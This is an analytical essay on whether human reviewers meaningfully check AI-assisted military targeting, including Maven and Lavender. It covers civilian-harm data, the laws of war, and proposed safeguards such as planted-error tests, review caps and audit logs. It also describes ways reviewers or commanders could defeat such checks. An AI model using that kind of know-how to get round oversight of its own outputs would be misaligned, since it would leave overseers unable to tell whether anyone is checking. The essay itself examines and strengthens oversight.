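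One Cigna document estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a refusal under the system. If 10 per cent of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, and 5 per cent of those 30,000 patients appealed and won, the company would see 1,500 mistakes, an apparent error rate of 0.5 per cent. The real rate is unknown, and patients with a good case may be more likely to appeal, but managers who looked only at successful appeals would have reason to think the software was rarely wrong.

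People whose relatives die in a mistaken strike usually have no one to appeal to. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was an exception, because China could demand an explanation and the United States badly wanted to give one. Afterwards, NATO officials announced an "iron-clad requirement" that people with first-hand knowledge of a target must review it. The Pentagon's intelligence and mapping agencies set up faster ways to update critical databases, and government agencies had to report whenever a foreign embassy moved. If the bombs had killed a family in an ordinary house instead, the strike might have been recorded as a successful attack on an arms agency.

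### Telling routine approval from justified trust

A reviewer who approves almost everything may be rubber-stamping or may be checking the work of very good software, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. The organisation has three kinds of evidence that can distinguish them, but each can mislead by itself. In an invented example, two headquarters each review 1,000 targets, 10 of which are wrong. Another 30 known mistakes have been added to each queue, with a safeguard that keeps them from reaching a weapon.

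| | Rubber-stamping | Justified trust |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets rejected | 5 of 1,000 | 9 of 1,000 |
| Time spent on most targets | 18 to 22 seconds | 15 seconds to 4 minutes |
| Planted mistakes rejected | 3 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

A commander could easily treat the two rejection rates, 0.5 and 0.9 per cent, as the same. Four of the five targets rejected by the headquarters on the left might have been valid. The rate is even less informative over short periods. If 1 per cent of targets are wrong, a perfect reviewer who checks 45 in an hour has a 64 per cent chance of rejecting none.

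A low rejection rate is informative only when compared with an independent measure of how often the software is wrong. To get that measure, a separate team has to fully investigate a random sample of proposals. If 10 per cent of the sample is wrong and reviewers reject 1 per cent of proposals, they are missing at least nine in ten mistakes. Israel reportedly took such a sample for Lavender, but the IDF has not published a rejection rate to compare with it.

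A high rejection rate does not prove that review is good. In 1999, NATO governments rejected or delayed many targets but still did not stop the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because their objections were not about whether the building had been correctly identified.

Review times can help identify routine approval because real checking takes longer when the evidence is doubtful. Someone who spends about 20 seconds on every target, clear or unclear, is probably following a routine. Fifty decisions with the same time stamp, as when a Cigna doctor signed a batch, can't have been reviewed individually. A fast decision on an easy target is not a failing, so review times should be compared with difficulty for the targets that went forward. Long times can mislead too, because people can leave a file open while they do something else. If a headquarters sets a minimum of 60 seconds and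 most reviews last 61 or 62, the reviewers are probably just waiting for the minimum to pass. It would be better to know whether they opened the evidence.

Planting mistakes is the most direct test of whether reviewers are checking, because the organisation knows the right answers. A reviewer who catches none of 30 planted mistakes almost certainly catches fewer than one in ten. The result doesn't show whether trust in the software is justified. If the software makes almost no mistakes, few people would be harmed by mistake even when reviewers fail the test, but the organisation would be relying on the software alone, even though reviewers still sign the approvals.

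The planted mistakes also have to resemble the real ones. An officer who checks only that each target is male would score perfectly if the planted mistakes were all women, but would approve every one if they were fighters' brothers or male cousins.

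## Does faster targeting leave more time for judgment, or less?

A reviewer needs more time to tell a fighter from his brother than to tell a man from a woman. Developers and buyers of targeting software say it gives reviewers that extra time because machines now do the clerical work. Critics say armed forces use the saved time for more targets.

### The case that software gives time back

The shortest form of the defenders' argument is Drew Cukor's recollection that analysis took up only 3 per cent of staff time. On that figure, an analyst on a ten-hour shift had 18 minutes to think about what the data meant. According to CSIS, analysts spent much of the rest consulting several systems that didn't connect, and sometimes collecting printouts from terminals in different places. Walking to another terminal doesn't help an analyst judge a building, so a commander who cares about scrutiny has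 good reason to automate that work first.

According to CSIS, drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock and no one reviewed the footage. Software and a short human check would have been more review than those recordings got. Reviewing such footage can help protect civilians as well as find the enemy, because a week of video may show children crossing a courtyard every morning. CSIS also says that Maven displays the location of civilian populations on the same screen as the target and the available weapons.

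Slow procedures also lead to mistakes. People spent weeks reviewing the nomination that led NATO to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and had years to check the record that listed the Minab school as a military site, but in both cases they didn't look at the right evidence. Albergotti reports that AI in targeting mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, where time is shortest, which also supports the defenders' case.

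The time available to strike a moving target depends on when the enemy moves it. Suppose a missile launcher will drive off in ten minutes and staff need eight of them to pass coordinates between systems, leaving two to decide whether to fire. If software cuts the passing to one minute, nine are left for the decision, without giving up any targets. Missing the deadline is also dangerous, since the launcher may fire at a barracks or a town. Klare quotes Admiral Cooper making the military's version of this argument in March, when he said AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

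Some of those decisions need all the time available. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, an October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, notes that under British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. In the article's example, intelligence has located an enemy commander responsible for many deaths, and a strike would be lawful. But he is also in secret talks about a ceasefire, which his death would almost certainly end, and he is preparing to leave for an unknown place. No software can settle whether to strike him, but it can give the person who has to decide a few more minutes.

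CSIS claims that Maven speeds up targeting without reducing rigour because users can check the labels the AI has applied. This is the weak point in the defenders' case, because being able to check a label doesn't show how long an analyst spends checking it. An artillery targeter using a screen that allowed such checks clicked "accept, accept, accept".

### What the critics think happens instead

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person who presses the button may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system's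 recommendation.

Freeing time addresses only one of those three complaints. A reviewer with an extra ten minutes and no access to the original intercept is still guessing, and one whose superiors waive warnings to keep targets coming may have the time and the evidence but be unable to stop anything. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, who came from three advocacy or policy organisations, Human Rights Watch and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so nobody was there to argue that Maven had improved the information reviewers see.

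A War on the Rocks article that favours using AI in targeting gives reasons to doubt that it has left more time for judgment. Software that sorts targets determines which options a commander sees, a problem the article calls the "triage trap". If the commander checks why the system ranked one building above another, that can use up the time the system saved. The article concludes that Western armed forces can't keep their present standard of human oversight at machine speed, which directly contradicts CSIS. It also mistakes the 86-second average gap between strikes in Iran for time per decision, but its argument doesn't depend on that figure.

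In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) survey ethical objections to military decision-support systems. One objection is that the way a system frames a choice can weaken the user's judgment. Another is that its suggestions can feed existing biases, including a bias toward acting rather than waiting. They cite Schwarz among the scholars who fear that such systems undermine people's ability to "meaningfully control" military force. They also cite Fritz (2024), who defends deferring to the software under certain conditions.

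Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. They separate software that processes intelligence, for example by finding vehicles in video, from software that nominates or recommends targets. The defenders' case is strongest for the first kind, which does work that people did badly or not at all, while the critics' is strongest for the second, because ranking targets is part of the judgment. Maven does both, and some of the hours it reportedly saved Centcom before the attack on Iran had been spent on that judgment.

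The remaining criticism is that speed becomes an aim in itself. Klare writes that after a strike, Maven combined with Anthropic's Claude can read the damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Staff who work this way have no natural pause in which to use the time they save, because the next list arrives as soon as they finish the last one. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, adds that these systems can give people more data than they can process, and that errors become harder to catch as the connected systems speed up. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". According to Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, likewise warns that the people who are supposed to verify targets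 may become too willing to defer. These are predictions from people who study the subject, none of whom measured reviewers at work.

A 2019 strike in Syria shows how software can create new decisions as well as shorten existing ones. While American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, most surveillance was pointed at the compound. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's algorithms picked out a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm.

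Without the software, the commander might not have had a decision to make. But the defenders can also cite this case, because a vehicle near a raid may carry fighters, and the soldiers on the ground would want to know about it. Nobody has published how long the commander had, or whether anyone tried to find out who was inside. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

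### Scrutiny or volume

The two sides mostly agree that the software saves time, but they disagree about what armed forces do with the time saved. A worked example shows how much the time left for judgment depends on that.

Take Cukor's proportions and an invented analyst who handles ten targets in a ten-hour shift. Each target gets 60 minutes, of which 58.2 go on gathering data and 1.8 on judging it. Software then removes a share *c* of the gathering, and the headquarters raises the number of targets by a factor *V*, with the same staff:

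Judging time per target = 60 ÷ *V* − 58.2 × (1 − *c*) minutes

| Targets per shift | If software removes 90% of the gathering | If software removes 99% of the gathering |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as before | 54 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 20 | 24 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 11 seconds | 5.4 minutes |
| 500 | Not possible | 37 seconds |

If software removes 90 per cent of the gathering, the headquarters can handle nearly eight times as many targets before judging time per target falls below the old 108 seconds. If it removes 99 per cent, the limit is about 25 times as many. Below those limits, the headquarters can handle more targets and still spend longer judging each one. The anonymous official who gave Manson the American capacity figures claimed a tenfold rise and then a fiftyfold one. The baseline is doubtful and the staff numbers are unknown, but on these assumptions a fiftyfold rise with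 the same staff would leave less time to judge each target, even if the software did almost all the clerical work.

The table leaves out another use for the saved hours, which is to run a smaller staff like the corps's 20-person cell. Hours saved by cutting analysts are not available for scrutiny. Defenders often claim both smaller staffs and more time for scrutiny, but they can have both only if the software saves enough hours for each.

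The evidence on how the saved time is used is thin, but it favours the critics. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the code as AI produced more of it. If the unnamed sources are right, Centcom didn't use the hours it saved on target lists to re-vet old records before the attack on Iran. But the rush came from a political demand for an overwhelming first day, which slower software might not have changed.

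### Somalia before and after Maven

On 18 November 2026 Airwars and the American news site The Intercept published the only public attempt so far to compare civilian harm before and after Maven arrived in a war. Namir Shabibi wrote both versions. They compare the periods before and after December 2017, when the Pentagon introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in Somalia, where American special forces were stationed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version, reports that American forces had by then spent over a decade attacking al-Shabaab and other armed groups in Somalia.

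The comparison covers two years on each side. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept's article, gives the results. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes Airwars documented | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
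| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, and the minimum estimate of civilian deaths rose by a factor of 3.2. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

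If staff had more time to check, they should have harmed civilians in a smaller share of strikes. Instead the share rose, from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). But these numbers are small, and if the true risk had been the same in all four years, a gap this large in either direction would still turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. The result gives no sign that Maven made strikes safer, and it isn't strong evidence that strikes became more dangerous.

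There is also a dispute about who counts as a victim. By February 2020, US Africa Command had admitted only two civilian casualties from hundreds of air strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The Intercept (2020) found that the command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, which alleged that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command evidently didn't accept those reports. Airwars counts from local reports and uses its lowest estimate. That is a reasonable way to count deaths that the attacker won't confirm, but the count can include strikes that somebody else carried out.

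The new comparison seems to count broadly. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions for the whole campaign since 2007. The two minimums in the comparison add up to 104 for just four years. Either Airwars has since added cases, or the comparison includes strikes that the archived total leaves out. According to the same page, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, first gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Record-keeping may therefore differ somewhat between the second year after Maven's arrival and the three years before it.

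### What else changed in Somalia

Shabibi doesn't claim that Maven caused the rise, and names several other causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened that rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. It also used private contractors more widely.

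Any of these could raise civilian deaths even without software. The lower sign-off level especially complicates the comparison because it removes reviewers, which cuts the human time spent on a target for reasons unrelated to AI. The looser rules were in force throughout the later period but only in the last part of the earlier one, so the two periods differ in the respect that matters most.

Strike counts by presidency support the same conclusion. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*, which draws on figures from the think tank New America, gives 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first four, 51 in Joe Biden's four, and at least 190 in under a year and a half of Trump's second term. Maven improved throughout, yet strikes fell by three quarters under Biden and then rose again. The number of strikes appears to vary far more with the president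 than with the software, although public sources don't show how much forces in Somalia used Maven in the later years.

Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports an Airwars finding that civilian deaths and injuries from air strikes in Somalia also dropped significantly from 2020, just after Shabibi's second period ends. Extending the comparison to 2022 would probably make Maven look better, for reasons equally unrelated to it.

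A wider investigation, backed by the network Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, reviewed 884 American and coalition air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia between 2007 and May 2025. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that the investigation linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders may accept. The investigation also used Airwars' data, so it isn't an independent check on the Somalia counts, but it covers many places and years in which Maven played no part.

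Maven may not have had much influence on the early strikes. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the first algorithms, which didn't yet rank targets or propose weapons. Bot Mutiny adds, citing Manson's book, that the first generation of models was right less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there. If accuracy there was nearly that low, though, the analysts were spending their time throwing out false detections.

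Shabibi, one of the critics, points out that the increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets and speeding up the cycle. If software makes targets easier to find, and a government then loosens its rules so that it can hit them, the software and the policy work together, and it makes little sense to attribute some deaths to one and some to the other. That may have happened, but we can't tell from the strike counts alone, because the new rules would have produced the same rise with the old equipment.

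The article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but didn't dispute the figures or offer others. So Shabibi is right that there is no evidence from Somalia that Maven reduced harm, though there is also no good evidence from Somalia that it increased harm.

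### The records that would decide it

Shabibi writes that the number of American strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted is classified, but the Pentagon may not have a full count. According to Hehir, when journalists or campaigners asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI. If it can't, it also can't compare strikes made with and without the software, and its officials have no better basis than their critics for saying that the software protects civilians. Gary Marcus argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, written just after the Minab strike, that until the military does empirical studies of collateral damage, "we won't really know whether AI is helping or hurting".

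The most useful record would show how much person-time reviewers at one headquarters spent on each target that went forward, before and after the headquarters adopted Maven. Defenders should expect that time to hold steady or rise as clerical work disappears, while critics should expect it to fall as targets multiply. The record would have to count only time with the evidence open. It should also give the number of staff, because otherwise a smaller team would look more efficient.

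Time per decision alone wouldn't be enough to judge the effect of faster targeting, since twenty minutes with a misleading file does little to improve a decision. Researchers would also need to measure harm per strike, grouped by the rules in force at the time. In Somalia, the administration loosened the rules and Maven arrived, so either could have affected harm. The closest thing to a fair test would be to compare Somalia with a country where the administration loosened the rules in the same months but Maven never arrived. If harm per strike rose equally in both, the looser rules would be the likely cause.

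An exercise could test the central disagreement more directly. Two staffs of equal size would use the same software on the same stream of targets, which would include known mistakes. One staff would have to finish a fixed number of targets in the day, and the other would have to meet an hourly rate that rises whenever it keeps up. If the first staff catches more mistakes than a staff working by hand, the defenders are right about what the software makes possible. If the second catches fewer than the staff working by hand, the critics are right about what a throughput goal does to that benefit. Both results could easily occur.

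It gets harder each year to compare commands that have Maven with those that don't. The Joint Staff, the regional commands and NATO allies all use it, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 users, up from a reported 20,000 in May 2025. It would probably be better to compare current targeting with targeting from the years when staffs still worked from printouts, if headquarters have kept the target folders and approval logs from that time.

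## What do the rules require, and what could keep review real?

No treaty limits how quickly militaries can make targeting decisions. The laws of war require the people who plan or decide on an attack to check what they are attacking, but mostly let them choose how.

### The duty to verify

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to take constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation, not only when someone approves a strike. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard these rules as customary law, which binds even states outside the treaty. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, applies them to the United States on that basis.

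Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A vague worry does not trigger this duty, but under a separate rule, Article 52, attackers who are unsure about a school, a house or another place that civilians normally use must presume it is civilian. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to reject such a presumption but has included a version of it since 2023.

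Both rules depend on somebody noticing a problem. The Minab school was listed in its file as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so a reviewer who relied on the file had no doubt to resolve in the school's favour. A reviewer with five seconds for each target has little chance to develop doubts.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances of the attack. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), published on the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, lists the available information, the time for verification and the technical means among those circumstances. Many governments use a definition that adds "humanitarian and military considerations". Soldiers under fire from a house may therefore be able to give it only a quick look, while planners who choose a warehouse a week ahead may be able to check more thoroughly.

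Völkerrechtsblog notes that no general list of measures applies to every strike, because attacks differ too much. A minimum time per decision would have the same problem. Thirty seconds is too long for a crew facing an incoming missile and far too short for deciding whether to strike a family home. A minimum could even weaken the duty to do everything feasible, since an officer could claim to have met it by spending the required 30 seconds.

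The standard can also become stricter as tools improve, so the technology that speeds up targeting also increases the checking the law requires, at least from armed forces that own it. Journalists identified the Minab school from open sources, which makes it hard to believe that military staff couldn't have done so. A headquarters with software that compares old and new satellite images in seconds will struggle to argue that the comparison wasn't feasible.

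### When commanders create the rush

Commanders often decide how much time there is to check targets. Before the attack on Iran, the demand for an overwhelming first day reportedly shortened the period for finalising targets. No court appears to have decided whether an attacker can excuse a missed check by citing a time shortage it created.

There is a respectable argument that it can. Surprise is a military consideration, and an attacker who spreads the opening strikes over two weeks gives the enemy time to move its launchers and use them. Courts also judge commanders on what they knew at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. Similarly, the United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that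 a target is lawful satisfies the duty, according to Just Security.

The counterargument is that the duty of constant care applies during planning, when a commander sets the pace. If a faster pace reduced the duty, an army that planned badly would owe civilians less than one that planned well. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 air war for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets. Much of that is peacetime work, and an attacker who neglected it can't fairly use the pressure of the war's first day as an excuse. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, concludes that armed forces must take sufficient time to verify targets that algorithms generate. That requirement would make little sense if commanders could set a pace that left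 no time for verification.

The same committee also wrote that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily show that they are inadequate. By that reasoning, a headquarters could defend a process that gets 99 per cent of its targets right, although at 1,000 targets a day it would produce ten wrong strikes daily. The committee recommended no investigation of the senior officers over the bombing of the Chinese embassy, because other agencies had given them wrong information.

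A sensible way to choose between these positions is to ask, for each target, what the attacker would have lost by waiting. Rendulic thought he had no time, and a crew tracking a launcher may have ten minutes. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile "everything feasible" with using intelligence that was years out of date against a fixed site the Americans could freely observe. By that test, the need for surprise could excuse a quick check of the launchers in the opening assault but not of the building in Minab.

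### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known American rule on human control is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the new version the first major update.

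Lawfare, an American site on national security law, explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons determines which designs need an extra round of formal review before development. It neither bans nor permits any type of weapon. People on both sides of the debate have misread it. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed it banned autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups outside seemed to imagine a secret stockpile of them.

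The directive probably does not cover decision-support software. It covers weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and also semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A launcher whose built-in software finds and ranks targets for its crew would fall under it. Maven is much less likely to, because it ranks targets for many weapons and is not itself a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system and says that this would require a new definition, which implies that the present one does not cover the whole chain. Even if the directive applied, an official could defend a ten-second approval as "appropriate" without breaking any stated limit. American officials have explained that the word is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation.

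The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no replacement appears to be public. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) recommends updating the definitions rather than rewriting them. If the new text leaves out software that proposes targets to people, it will not cover most of the systems in this debate.

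In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting publication, which Bloomberg reviewed for a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and predicts a faster tempo of operations. The publication also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, but this statement doesn't specify how long the human has to decide.

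### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has addressed speed more directly. In a 2023 article on its law blog, its advisers Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds argued that a faster tempo brings extra risk to civilians. They recommended "tactical patience", a military term for deliberately slowing a decision to see and understand more before acting. The ICRC holds that AI should support human judgment and not displace it, but it does not specify how much time a person needs.

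Governments have spent most of their effort on a different problem, weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. A UN group of experts in Geneva has discussed these weapons since 2017, but it decides by consensus, so any large military power can block a binding text. Its mandate was to draft elements of an agreement and report to a treaty review conference in November 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban, and campaigners want a requirement of "meaningful human control", a stricter phrase than the American one. Under either proposal, a system like Lavender could still fall outside the rules as long as an officer approved each strike.

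The international process on decision-support systems is newer and weaker than the one on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. A US-led political declaration from 2023 covers decision-support systems and calls for training that helps personnel resist automation bias. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but it is voluntary and does not mention review time.

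### How lawyers judged Minab

Nearly all published legal opinion holds that the Minab strike broke the duty to verify, and the disagreement is over whether it was also a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* said in March that the reported findings could not amount to "a blameless mistake". Just Security finds that failing to check the building's current status would itself break the law, apart from the violation of hitting a civilian object. It also raises a question about the later missiles that hit the compound, since a headquarters that had checked the result of the first might have stopped the rest.

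The dispute over war crimes is about what the people involved knew. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors normally have to prove intent and knowledge, and Just Security argues that an old database entry falls well short of that. Under other readings of the law, recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious risk, is enough. The United States has not joined the court, and Just Security suggests that a charge of dereliction of duty in an American military court is more realistic, because prosecutors would only have to show that someone neglected a known duty.

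Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, takes a more severe view in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She says that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks the failure in the Minab strike was so obvious that it would be hard to argue the targeting staff had not at least accepted the risk.

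Neither analysis considered the alerts that CNN reported in July. Just Security wrote that a case against commanders was unlikely unless somebody had specifically warned them of the wrong classification. The alerts reportedly flagged the intelligence as old, which is a weaker warning. A commander who overrode them knew that some targets might have changed but did not know that one was a school. Whether that counts as recklessness probably depends on how many of the opening targets had changed and whether anyone could have guessed the number.

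On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US strike on the school in Iran was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The mission judged the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target to be more than negligence, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It concluded that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. It also found that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door, as Gulf News reports in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

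The mission's account differs in one respect from the leaks from the Pentagon. The mission said that the United States had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN described an outdated record of a naval facility. Haste would be easier to defend if the target were a commander, who could leave within the hour, than if it were a building. The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is also lower than the one a criminal court would apply, and its report is not legally binding.

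The US government rejected the findings without answering them in detail. The White House said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility because the United States had left the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, but even if that is true, it does not rebut a finding of recklessness.

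### Setting a minimum time or a cap

Human Rights Watch wants armed forces not to base targeting decisions solely on AI recommendations. The IDF says it already follows such a rule. An officer who took 20 seconds to check that a target was male would have complied with it, so a useful safeguard has to improve the check as well as require one.

The most obvious safeguard is a minimum review time. Andersin's call for "sufficient" time and the ICRC's tactical patience both point toward one, but neither gives a number, and no armed force is known to have adopted a minimum. A minimum limits throughput. Twenty reviewers with a two-minute minimum could review at most 600 targets an hour. A commander who wanted 1,000 would have to ask for 14 more reviewers, whereas without a minimum the reviews could get shorter without anyone noticing.

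If a rule required at least two minutes of review per target, reviewers could still wait out the two minutes without looking. The rule would also need an exception for urgent threats, and staff in a hurry would have reason to call more targets urgent. It would do more good to require certain steps, such as opening a satellite image less than a month old, and to give reviewers as much time as those steps need.

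A cap on targets per reviewer has a longer record, though in medicine. In the 1980s American newspapers reported that overworked laboratories were missing cancers on Pap smears, a screening test for cervical cancer. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, and its regulations limit a technician to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. A technician who reads 100 slides in eight hours has an average of 4.8 minutes for each. Laboratories must also recheck at least 10 per cent of the slides that technicians judged normal.

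Nobody appears to have proposed such a cap for targeting staff, although Gupta and Srivastava's advice to limit what arrives in an operator's queue comes close. A cap would stop a headquarters from raising its rate by asking the same people to work faster. Unlike a minimum time per decision, it would let reviewers decide easy cases quickly and spend more time on hard ones.

Commanders could get around the cap by adding reviewers who know little about the country or the weapons, or by counting a batch of fifty targets as one decision. A cap on analysts would not stop a general from approving a list of 300 names in one sitting. Targets above the cap would have to count as rejected, whereas a laboratory can send its extra slides elsewhere or return them the next day. A headquarters would probably ask for a waiver on the first day of a war, when the temptation to exceed the cap is strongest.

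### More time for homes, schools and dual-use sites

A headquarters could give extra time to places where civilians are likely to be, rather than slowing every decision. These would include dual-use sites, such as a bridge or power station that serves both an army and a town. The presumption in Article 52 supports this approach, and American practice has included parts of it, in optional vetting and in the civilian-harm reviews that the administration cut.

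Reviewers can spend longer on the riskiest targets without increasing total review time. Spending 30 minutes on each of the 200 riskiest targets in 1,000 and five minutes on each of the other 800 takes about 167 hours, the same as spending ten minutes on every target.

Extra time for risky targets helps only if someone first recognises them as risky. The Minab record listed the building as Revolutionary Guard property, so a rule for schools would not have applied. A better trigger would use facts that don't depend on the old label, such as whether the building stands in a town, whether it has its own street entrance and how long ago anyone compared images of it. The Minab school would probably have met those criteria.

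In Gaza, a rule requiring officers to spend half an hour on every strike against a home would have covered strikes on most of the junior operatives on Lavender's list, because the army reportedly attacked them at home. A commander would then have had to strike fewer of them, assign many more officers or define "home" narrowly. The rule would help only if someone outside the chain of command decided what counted as a home.

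### Warnings that leave a record

The reported problem at Minab was that senior commanders could set aside a warning for many targets at once. A headquarters could still let commanders override a warning about stale data but require them to enter a name and a reason for each target. If 600 of 1,000 targets carried the warning and each entry took two minutes, overriding them all would take 20 hours of senior officers' time, and checking the worst records would start to look quicker.

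Bo supports the first half of this idea. She says that AI targeting platforms already have functions that flag how recent the data are and prompt further checks, and that failing to set them up properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. The written-reason requirement is based more on CNN's account than on any official proposal. No published American rule imposes it, although the April doctrine, which the public has seen only in fragments, could contain something similar.

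Staff could defeat the rule by pasting the same sentence into 600 entries. Someone might also clear the warning by resetting the date on a file without looking at the building. To keep alerts informative, the system would have to distinguish a two-year-old record of an airfield from a ten-year-old record of a building in a town.

A written override shows that the commander knew of the risk, which a prosecutor must prove in a recklessness case. That should make commanders think harder before signing, but it also gives armed forces a reason to avoid creating the record, or to switch off the warning so that nobody knowingly ignores it. A headquarters would need a separate duty to display the age of the data, so that it could not protect its officers by keeping them ignorant.

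### Logs that outsiders can audit

Bo also recommends better logging of decisions, including audit trails based on blockchains, which are shared records that are very hard to alter. A useful log would show when a reviewer opened a file, what evidence they looked at, what they decided and who overrode them. With such a log, investigators at Minab could tell whether the alert was visible in Maven.

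Collecting the data should cost little, but getting someone independent to read it would be harder. The Pentagon has kept its Minab report from the public for months, and it would be at least as reluctant to publish logs that reveal how its targeting works. An inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearances could read the logs in secret and publish only summary statistics, such as the typical review time and the share of targets rejected. No armed force is known to have given outsiders this kind of access. The public learned about Cigna's 1.2-second reviews only because somebody passed internal documents to journalists.

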